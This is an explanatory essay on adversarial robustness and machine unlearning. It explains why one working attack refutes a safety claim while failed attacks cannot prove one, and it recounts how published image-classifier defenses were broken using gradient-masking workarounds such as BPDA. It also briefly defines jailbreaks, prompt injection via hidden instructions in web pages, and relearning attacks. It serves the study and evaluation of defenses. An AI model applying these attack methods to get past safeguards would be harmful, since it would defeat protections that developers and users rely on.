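# Why attacks on AI defenses and unlearning can be verified and safety claims cannot

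## What a successful attack proves and what a defense claim would need

Adversarial robustness is the study of how well models withstand attackers who choose inputs to make them fail. Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. Researchers in both fields make similar safety claims, such as that no attacker of a certain kind can fool a classifier, get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot, or recover deleted knowledge. One working attack refutes such a claim, and other researchers can check the attack by running it again. No number of failed attacks proves the claim, although some failures are much stronger evidence than others.

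An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In the standard case, an attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. An attacker with white-box access, who can read the model's weights, can compute how the output responds to each pixel (the gradient) and change every pixel in the direction that makes an error more likely. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, notes that such changes can reduce a classifier with better than human accuracy on ordinary images to random guessing. It also reports that other researchers quickly find fault with most papers that propose a defense.

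A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and some add filters that read the prompt and the reply. Refusal training usually leaves the knowledge behind the answer in the model, so the attacker only has to find a wording that the training did not cover. In a related attack, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. The range of attacks and the meaning of success are both vaguer for text than for images. Text has no good equivalent of a small pixel change, so the attacker may type anything, and somebody has to judge whether the reply was harmful.

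Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge, perhaps because a person wants their data deleted or because the knowledge is dangerous. Retraining from scratch without that data is the sure method, but for a large model it costs too much to do on request, so researchers adjust the existing weights instead. They train the model to do badly on a forget set, the data whose influence should go, while keeping its performance on a retain set, the data whose influence should stay. A model that answers badly may still have the knowledge in its weights, so testers use a relearning attack, in which they train the unlearned model a little further and see whether the removed knowledge returns. If the test is careless, the extra training can itself teach the model the answers.

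### One example against every attack

A single example proves that an attack exists, but proving that no attack exists requires ruling out every possible attack. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes the robustness of a classifier as a formula that begins with "for all": for every image in a chosen set, and every altered image within a distance ε of it, the classifier gives both the same label. One such pair with different labels disproves the formula, while a proof has to cover all the pairs, and there are far too many to try one by one.

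A claim to withstand "every attack" must limit the attacker, because an attacker with no limits could defeat any defense by swapping the photograph of a dog for one of a cat, or by flipping bits in the model's memory. Researchers state these limits in a threat model, which sets out what attackers may know and change, and what resources they may use. Carlini and colleagues consider the threat model part of the defense itself, since without one a defense claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. The threat model also determines which attacks count as breaking the defense. If researchers claim that a defense withstands changes of up to 1.5 in the L2 norm (the straight-line distance between two images), a successful attack that measures its changes in another norm may be useful research, but it has not broken the defense, because nobody claimed that kind of robustness.

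Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, as long as it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

The rule matters because the defender moves first. Once a defense is public, an attacker can study it and build an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defense. Existing attacks were tuned on existing defenses and may fail on a new one even if it is unsafe. The textbook example is gradient masking, in which a defense leaves the classifier's errors in place but makes its gradients useless, so attacks that follow gradients fail. An attacker who understands this can still find the errors by optimizing a different quantity or by using only the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues call testing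 against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". That seems right, because when an old attack fails on a new defense, the failure mostly reflects a poor match between the two.

### Robust accuracy and the two bounds on it

For image classifiers the claim can be made exact. Suppose the threat model lets an attacker replace an image x by any image x′ in a set S(x), for instance all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. True robust accuracy is the average over inputs of the worst case over the allowed changes:

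$$
\text{RA}(f) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]
$$

Here f is the classifier and y the correct label. The bracket equals 1 if f gives the label y to every image in S(x), and 0 if even one image gets another label. Carlini and colleagues give an equivalent definition that uses the largest loss instead of the smallest score, and add that the quantity is usually intractable to compute exactly. The difficulty is in computing the minimum inside the bracket, since a few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs are enough to estimate the average.

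An attack is a procedure that picks one image from S(x). The classifier does at least as well on that image as on the worst image in the set, so its accuracy under attack is never below its true robust accuracy. **Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy**, or equivalently, a lower bound on vulnerability. Even a weak attack gives a valid bound, though a loose one.

A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof, for a given x, that every image in S(x) gets the right label. Some methods prove this exactly and others, such as randomized smoothing, prove it with high probability for a classifier that averages over random noise. An input with a valid certificate must count as 1 in the formula. Inputs without one may count as 1 or 0. **Every certificate therefore contributes to a lower bound on robust accuracy.**

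An invented example shows how the bounds fit together. Take 100 test images and four attacks, all within the same threat model.

| Measurement on the same 100 images | Result | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack A | 62% | Upper bound |
| Accuracy under attack B | 55% | Upper bound |
| Accuracy under attack C | 58% | Upper bound |
| Accuracy under attack D | 71% | Upper bound |
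| Images that survive all four attacks | 49% | Upper bound, the tightest here |
| Images with a certificate | 30% | Lower bound |

Attack B is the strongest single attack and breaks 45 images. The other three together break six images that B missed. If an image counts as lost when any attack breaks it, 51 are lost and 49 are left. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count over a comparison of averages because the minimum in the formula is over all changes to a particular image, and a real attacker can use whichever attack works on it.

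The true robust accuracy lies between 30% and 49%, because 19 images have neither a successful attack nor a proof. A fifth attack can lower the upper bound of 49% but not raise it, and a better proof method can raise the lower bound of 30%. If somebody broke one of the 30 certified images within the threat model, the proof or the software that produced it would be wrong. A team that ran only attack D would report 71%, which is a correct upper bound, but a reader who took it for the robust accuracy would overestimate it by at least 22 percentage points.

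These statements apply only to the 100 images. Generalizing to other images adds ordinary sampling error, and as Carlini and colleagues point out, a certificate for specific examples proves nothing about any other example. They consider this a key limitation of provable methods, since users mostly care about inputs that nobody has tested yet.

### Why a violation is quick to check and its absence is not

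Computing the minimum is hard in general, even for networks of ReLU units, which many classifiers use. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers whether such a network has an input that meets given linear constraints on both the input and the output. To check robustness, we let the input constraints describe the region around an image and the output constraint require that a particular wrong label score at least as high as the right one. We repeat the query for each wrong label, and any input that meets the constraints is a violation. *Reluplex* shows that answering such queries is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for one would give a fast method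 for every question in NP.

Anyone can check that an input violates a property by running it through the network and looking at the output. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether such an input exists is hard by turning 3-SAT, a famous hard problem, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three terms. A few ReLU units can compute an "or". If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the values of the n clauses, so its output can reach n exactly when some input satisfies them all. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether the output can reach n could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

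This proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that a violating input is a list of real numbers, and that nobody had shown that the list has a short description. They instead used a list of which ReLU units are active as the short proof, because the remaining problem is then a linear program that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They also found that the part of the network meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 let other values through, and replaced it. The result still holds, and they strengthened it by showing that the problem is already hard for networks with one layer and a single output.

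A safety claim is a claim that no attack succeeds, and nothing guarantees that it has a short proof. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verifying that a property holds is coNP-hard even for networks with two layers. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), a way to produce short proofs that no violating input exists, for every network, would prove that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. However, nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Such a proof would also show that no fast method can count the solutions of every NP problem, which *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a late November post on the blog Computational Complexity, lists as still unknown.

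Even in quite small networks, proving that no violation exists can take far more work than checking a violation, which takes a single pass through the network. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* reports 180 queries about a family of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units according to Katz and colleagues. For 113 of the queries, the verifier found that no violation exists. It does this by considering separately the cases where a unit is active and where it is not, and it keeps splitting cases until every branch ends in a contradiction. The proofs had over 1.46 million of these end points, or about 13,000 per query. An independent checker went through them and rejected 77, all of which a second, more precise solver then confirmed.

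NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Katz and colleagues did prove useful properties of these networks in reasonable time. Finding a violation can also be just as hard as ruling one out. The attacker's advantage is that a sceptic can confirm a violation in seconds, however long the search took. A defender can verify faster by giving up completeness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a complete verifier needs exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete one replaces the case splits with a fast approximation that sometimes fails to prove a true property. An image without a certificate is therefore not necessarily vulnerable, and the 30% in the example is only a lower bound.

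Proofs are harder to get for language models, partly because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A proof also needs a mathematical definition of the property being proved. Bollig remarks that defining mathematically when a picture shows a dog is so hard that, if we could do it, we would probably not need the network. Robustness avoids this problem because it only compares the labels of two similar images. "Never gives dangerous help" can't be reduced to such a comparison, so the evidence on jailbreaks comes almost entirely from attacks.

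### What 300 failed attempts measure

Testers who cannot prove that no attack works often count failed attempts instead. Suppose they draw 300 prompts independently at random from some source and none of them works. If the source's true success rate is p, the chance of 300 straight failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, so a bound of one in a million would require about three million trials without a success.

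The 1% bound applies to a single attempt, but attackers make more than one. At a success rate of exactly 1%, a person who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

A more serious problem is that the bound applies only to the source of prompts that was sampled. It doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed by using each result to choose the next attempt. A robustness claim covers every allowed input, so a single bad input makes it false, however rare that input is. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but an attacker who follows gradients may find the failure in an afternoon.

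The formula also requires the prompts to be independent, which is a strong assumption. Three hundred prompts from a handful of testers are often variations on a few ideas, and then their failures provide less information than 300 independent failures would.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a theorem about how sample size limits AI safety tests. Given a rule for scoring replies as harmful, a safety threshold and a maximum number of trials testers can run, there is a harm rate below which no test within that maximum can provide informative evidence of safety at that threshold by finding zero harmful replies, however varied the prompts. For harms this rare, the paper advises the field to require another kind of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The result is conditional because nobody knows which harms are that rare. It also assumes approximately independent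 trials and leaves open what happens when testers adapt their prompts as they go, which is the case that matters most for jailbreaks.

If skilled people who know a defense try for months to break it and fail, that is some evidence that the defense works. But their failures can't be used to calculate a confidence interval, because nobody has a list of all possible attacks from which to draw a random sample.

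### Sufficient measures and necessary ones

The same asymmetry exists throughout computer security, and Herley (2016) worked out its consequences in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*.

A system is secure if it will avoid bad outcomes. We can observe that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but we can never observe that it is secure, because it may still fail later. If someone claims that a measure is *sufficient*, they are claiming that every system with that measure is secure. One system that has the measure and fails anyway refutes the claim, but nothing can confirm it, since that would take an observation of security. Any general statement about the world has the same limitation. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, compare the claim to "all swans are white", which a single black swan would disprove no matter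 how many white swans had been seen.

A measure is *necessary* for security if every system without it is insecure. To refute a claim that a measure is necessary, a critic would have to show that some system without it is secure, which is impossible because nobody can observe security. Herley mentions using a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the rule that passwords must be longer, because the account could still be broken into later.

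Defenses therefore accumulate. A new attack, even an imagined one, is a reason to add a measure, but no observation is ever a reason to drop one. Herley uses password advice to show how absurd the result can be. A user who chose a distinct password for each of 100 accounts, at a modest strength of 40 random bits, would have to memorize 4,525 random bits. In an interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he said that the field had been wrong about passwords for decades and that unfalsifiable claims had cut it off from the feedback that would have shown this. A developer who stacks refusal training, an input filter and an output filter on a language model runs the same risk, because each layer addresses a plausible attack and a year without known attacks does not show that any layer is unnecessary.

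Herley thinks mathematics only partly solves this problem, because a proof of security starts from assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. The Diffie–Hellman method, by which two parties agree on a secret key over an open line, is secure if a certain mathematical problem is too hard for the attacker to solve. If that assumption is false, a successful attack will sooner or later reveal it. But if an assumption about what an attacker *can* do, such as steal the file of stored passwords, is too pessimistic, no observation will ever correct it.

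Certified robustness fits this account well, and it also marks a limit to Herley's pessimism. The claim that a fixed network gives the same label to every image within ε of a given one is about a mathematical function, so it can be proved, and later events cannot change the answer. The proof does not establish that attackers will keep their changes within ε. An attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the road sign is outside the threat model, and the theorem remains true. Some safety claims can therefore be verified for stated inputs and a stated threat model, but it remains uncertain whether that threat model describes real attackers.

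As a partial remedy for claims that cannot be proved, Herley suggests stating in advance when a measure should make a visible difference, so that the absence of a difference counts against it. This is often easy in machine learning. A team can replace the unfalsifiable claim "the model is unsafe without the input filter" with "without the input filter, this attack's success rate rises by at least ten points", and test it in a day by removing the filter and running the attack again. Carlini and colleagues recommend experiments of this sort, in which testers remove parts of a defense and attack what remains. The result holds only for the attack they used, and a layer that makes no difference to that attack may still stop a different one later.

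## Image-classifier defenses broken after publication, 2017 to 2024

Since 2017 a few research teams have taken published defenses for image classifiers, sometimes a dozen at a time, and attacked each one within the threat model its designers chose. Nearly all the defenses failed. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher first at Berkeley and later at Google, took part in all the main studies. He and his co-authors published the code for the three large ones, so readers don't have to rely on his judgment.

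Most of the experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small gray images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has about a million larger photographs. MNIST is the easiest to defend and ImageNet the hardest. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and under the usual threat model for CIFAR-10, an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

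### Ten detectors, 2017

Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect such inputs and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers of the previous year. They considered three attackers. The first does not know about the detector, the second has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector, and the third knows how the defender trained the detector but cannot read its weights. The third attacker trains a copy of the detector on other images and attacks the copy.

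The white-box attacker defeated all ten detectors, and so did the attacker who worked from a copy. Carlini and Wagner used a strict standard, counting a detector as defeated only when it did no better than chance. They also measured how much more the attacker had to change an image because of the detector. Five of the ten detectors required no extra change. Three methods that trained a neural network to spot adversarial examples raised the necessary change by 8% to 34%. A method that compared an image's internal representation with those of the training images raised it by 85% on MNIST but not at all on CIFAR-10. The best method ran the classifier many times with about half of its neurons switched off at random, and rejected images on which its outputs varied. It nearly doubled the necessary change on CIFAR-10, but a person often still could not tell the altered image from the original.

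The designers had seen much better results, largely because they had tested with weak attacks. One detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples that simple attacks produced. Carlini and Wagner tried a stronger attack that was not designed to evade detection. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of its adversarial examples and rejected 28% of ordinary images.

Another detector looked for patterns that rarely occur in ordinary images. Adversarial MNIST digits contained more of these patterns, but only because the attacks of the time happened to change pixels at the border of the image, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border alone. On CIFAR-10, where the photographs have no such border, the detector could not tell adversarial images from ordinary ones.

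### Obfuscated gradients and the defenses of ICLR 2018

A year later, most designers knew that their defenses had to withstand an attacker who follows gradients. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted a large group of new defenses for 2018. Most of the papers spent about half their length on evaluation, according to Carlini in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the nine accepted defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the weights. Seven of the nine owed their good results to what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that follows from the way a defense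 is built.

The standard gradient attack takes many small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel slightly along it, and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit.

Now suppose that a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees the image. Write g for the rounding and L for the classifier's error. By the chain rule, the gradient for each pixel is

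$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} L(g(x)) \;=\; g'(x_i)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{z=g(x)} \;=\; 0
$$

because a rounded value does not move when the original moves slightly, so g′ is zero almost everywhere. The attacker computes a gradient of zero and never leaves the starting image. The measured accuracy under attack is then as good as the accuracy without one.

The defense hides the direction of the attack, but the adversarial examples still exist and the attack is no harder to carry out. For example, a pixel at 0.53 rounds to 0.5. An attacker who raises it to 0.56 stays within the limit of 0.031, but the pixel now rounds to 0.6, so the change that reaches the classifier is more than three times as large as the one the attacker made.

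Athalye and colleagues get around this with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defense, rounding included, but sets g′ to 1 when computing the gradient, as if the rounding did nothing. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to a misclassified image. The result is still valid because the finished image has to fool the unmodified defense.

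Rounding produces what the study calls a shattered gradient. Defenses can also obfuscate gradients with randomness. If the defender resizes or masks the image differently each time, the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A third method is to run the image through a long chain of network evaluations, in which the gradient shrinks toward zero or grows extremely large. The attacker can replace the chain with an approximation or search over a different set of variables.

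| Defense (ICLR 2018) | Images | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy in the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 70% to over 95% | 55% |

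The table leaves out two of the seven defenses. One randomly switched off neurons, and its designers had tested it only against single-step attacks. Its accuracy fell to 0%. The other was a detector that its designers said they had never meant as a defense, and its accuracy fell to 5%. Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely broken, meaning they were no more accurate than guessing. The seventh, Defense-GAN, broke only partly. It replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, and Athalye and colleagues show that adversarial examples exist among those images too. A perfect version would therefore have 0% accuracy, but the real one finds the closest image imprecisely, which happens to disrupt the attack.

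The two defenses that held both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The combined model had been trained on examples from an attack that the encoding made much less effective.

### Warning signs

The warning signs all follow from the principle that an attacker with more options should never do worse. Attackers who can read the weights are free to ignore them, so they should do at least as well as attackers who can't. A multi-step attack should beat a single-step one. Success should rise with the size of the allowed change and reach 100% when there is no limit. If random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none, something is wrong with the gradient attack.

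Some of these signs were visible in the 2018 papers. "Thermometer Encoding" reported 80% accuracy under its own white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model. An attack with no limit on how much it could change the image fooled even the weakest version of Defense-GAN only 30% of the time.

A test that shows any of these signs is unreliable, but Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not catch every case, so a test that shows none can still be unreliable. Gradients can also disappear in undefended networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, describes ordinary trained networks that were so confident in their answers that the computer, with its limited numerical precision, rounded the gradient to zero. The study's attack avoids this by maximizing a different loss function.

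### Thirteen defenses with better tests, 2020

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To test whether the newer defenses were robust, they chose thirteen from three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They looked for a variety of ideas and took only one defense where they expected two to fail in the same way. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected speech recognition. Only three of the thirteen papers lacked an adaptive attack, according to Carlini's *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020).

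All thirteen defenses did worse than their designers had reported. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results. The authors picked defenses for variety, not at random, so the result doesn't estimate how often published defenses fail. But they did report the result for every defense they picked.

| Defense (2020 study, CIFAR-10) | Accuracy in the earlier tests | Accuracy in the new tests |
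|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, classifier plus detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 55% | 37% |

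Most of the defenses added little or no accuracy under attack. Mixup inference kept 43.9%, but the underlying model had 42.5% without it. ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40%. In a later talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini summed up the remaining accuracy as "roughly 0%", but the lower half of the table shows that this is too strong.

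One of the broken defenses used error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits flip. The designers gave each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 a binary codeword and trained a separate network to predict each bit. The system outputs the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted bits. An attacker would have to flip several bits at once, and the designers hoped that networks trained on different tasks would not share weaknesses. They reported 57% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.031, the usual limit.

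They also published a curve of accuracy against the size of the allowed change, and took its steep fall as evidence that they had not masked the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion because the curve still showed nearly 40% accuracy at a change of 0.5. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle of the range, so at that limit an attacker can turn every photograph into the same flat gray square. A classifier has to give all of these squares the same label, so with ten equally common classes it will be right 10% of the time. The higher accuracy on the curve meant that the designers' attack had missed adversarial examples.

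The cause was in the code, which squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, turned the results into probabilities, and took another logarithm to compute the loss. The gradient would remain usable with exact arithmetic, but a computer's limited precision makes it unstable. Tramèr and colleagues used only existing techniques to break the defense. They removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm and used a loss that compares the raw scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, from five random starting points each, and kept any success along the way, which brought accuracy below 5%.

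Some defenses failed even though nothing was wrong with their gradients. Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree in their less likely answers, and its original evaluation used attacks that ran for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%, then to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Three tries per image brought it to 7%, and a different kind of attack fooled the defense on the remaining images. Three of the many attacks in the original evaluation were nearly identical, so it was less thorough than it looked.

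### One changed line of code, 2024

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the top computer security conferences, accepted a defense called Sabre, which cleans each image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the previous state of the art. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0%.

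The published results for the defense Sabre already contained warning signs. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points to its reported accuracy of over 60% on MNIST when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5. Changes that large can turn every image into the same gray square, which limits any classifier to 10%. On a set of speech recordings, Sabre's accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under one, but an attack should not raise accuracy, because the attacker can always choose to change nothing. These problems were so well known that Carlini had the language model GPT-4 describe them from a published checklist and screenshots of the Sabre paper, then checked its answers.

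The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. Sabre's cleaning step has a usable gradient, but the code wrapped the step in BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a cruder one. Carlini removed the wrapper by editing one line. Accuracy on MNIST then fell below 5%, and to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

The designers accepted this result and added a rounding step that their paper had not mentioned. They had tried to write a version of rounding with a usable gradient, but its gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. This time BPDA was the right tool, and it took one line of code to add. The attack then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though on a model Carlini trained himself with the designers' code. On MNIST, where the new step made every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time.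 Earlier work had measured a 13% success rate against the same black-and-white rounding with no other defense, so Sabre itself seems to have contributed nothing.

The designers released two more versions. The first, in late May, rounded to eight levels and appeared to have 90% accuracy. Carlini skipped the rounding while computing the attack, restored it for the final measurement, and reduced accuracy to 0% on the designers' own model. The second, in early June, had no rounding, and the standard attack raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini added a minus sign to reverse the attack's steps, and accuracy dropped to 4%. He could not get the designers to check these last examples, so the only evidence for this result is his own run.

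Carlini published the designers' reply to an early draft. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed for Sabre to future work. They agreed with the theory that makes the reported accuracy at 0.5 impossible, but replied that no attack method is guaranteed to find the images in question. That may be true of gradient attacks, but changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into a gray square, which requires no search.

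Sabre's evaluation was faulty. Some of the reported accuracies were far above a limit that anyone could calculate by hand, so a reviewer could have rejected them without knowing of any attack that worked.

A careful evaluation can also miss an attack, and readers can't tell this from the paper. The closest example in the 2020 study is asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses ten detectors, one for each class. Its designers tested the detectors separately with standard attacks, then wrote an adaptive attack on the whole system. Tramèr and colleagues found no sign of masked gradients and at first expected their own attack to fail. However, the designers' attack had a flawed objective. An attacker only has to fool the detector for the label that the classifier now gives the image, but their attack was also optimized to fool the other detectors. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong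 label at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. More steps and restarts lowered it by only one further point, so they thought they were near the true value, though they could not prove it.

A checklist would have caught the errors in Sabre, but finding this error required a second team to rethink the attack from scratch.

### Why better practice did not end the failures

These defenses were broken partly because designers had tested them with adaptive attacks copied from earlier work instead of designing new ones. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for any given attack, it is possible to build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. They therefore think people have to design each attack by hand for the defense in question. BPDA, for example, exposed masked gradients in 2018 but hid the usable gradient in Sabre six years later.

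Designers also have little incentive to attack their own defenses thoroughly. Carlini describes designers who have spent six months on a defense and must then try seriously to break it. If they succeed, they have a negative result that no conference will accept. He doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, but good attacks take time, and designers have deadlines. They also have no clear point at which to stop, because a failed attack looks the same whether the defense is strong or the attack is poor.

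Breaking a defense takes experts considerable but not prohibitive effort. Carlini and his three co-authors took two months to break the thirteen defenses, or at most about three weeks of one person's time per defense. Designers who know machine learning but have no security experience would probably need longer. The computation required can also prevent testing. Tramèr and colleagues did not test one version of ME-Net because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time.

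Reviewers could make up for weak incentives, but too few of them know the subject. Carlini estimated that each leading machine learning conference was receiving 50 to 100 defense papers, so a few bad ones would get through by luck. He also thought that reviewers rejected modest papers with narrow threat models and favored those claiming a defense that worked against every attacker, which are the most likely to be wrong.

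Reviewers also give little credit for work that would catch the errors. In the talk mentioned above, Carlini shows a review that lists "defenses are broken by existing techniques" as a weakness of the 2020 study. The study's main finding was that designers could have broken their own defenses, because known techniques were enough. The reviewer's complaint was reasonable by the usual standards of a conference that rewards new methods, but a field that rewards only attacks with new ideas will leave the easy breaks to volunteers. By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses, and he offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one from a major security conference before he did.

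### Findings since 2024

Later that year, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the answers from several layers of one network. The defense had unusual evidence in its favor. When its designers used the gradients to turn a blank image into a cat, the result looked like a cat, as it does with networks that really are robust. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports attacks that cut its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

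They first checked the attack that the designers had used to test their defense, following a method that others had published. The method is to retrain the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then run the designers' attack on the retrained network. A working attack should find all of these examples, but this one found 60%. This showed that the designers' attack was too weak, even before anybody had built a better one. When they built their own attack, the largest gain came from making an easier model that simply averaged the layers' answers, attacking that model, and trying the resulting images on the real defense.

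The first version of this study was wrong because a bug let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the threat model allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the designers of the defense, found the bug. Attack claims can therefore fail too, but a skeptic can check whether an attack stayed within the limit by measuring the distance between the original and altered images. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial examples to a file and checking them with a separate program.

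Diffusion purification defenses, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model in many small steps, have a similar history. Computing the gradient through all of the steps takes a lot of computation, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that most designers treated BPDA, which avoids that computation, as the strongest available attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients, averaged them over the randomness, and found two such defenses weaker than their designers had claimed. For one of them, DiffPure, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an original figure of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 and a later estimate of about 46.84%, which is still far above the near-zero results of 2018.

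At least one recent defense of this general type has done better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. An older compression model collapsed under adaptive attacks, while models that produce realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. Attacks that used the true gradient were the most effective or close to it, as expected when nothing masks the gradient. At twice the usual limit, though, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better, which is a warning sign of masking.

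There is no standard procedure for finding masked gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, lists the problem as unresolved and finds no single method that covers fixed defenses, randomized defenses, models that combine text and images, and AI agents. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle of defenses and breaks, and concludes that no defense yet combines proofs, practical robustness and scalability.

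The same mistake has also spread to defenses against model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's training data, such as photographs of faces, from the model itself. Designers of these defenses altered the gradients that the attack relies on but kept testing with fixed attacks. Some of the defenses seemed to escape a known tradeoff, in which models that protect their training data better are easier to fool with adversarial examples. When *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) adapted the attacks to the defenses, much of this apparent exception disappeared.

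## Robustness claims that have held: adversarial training and certified bounds

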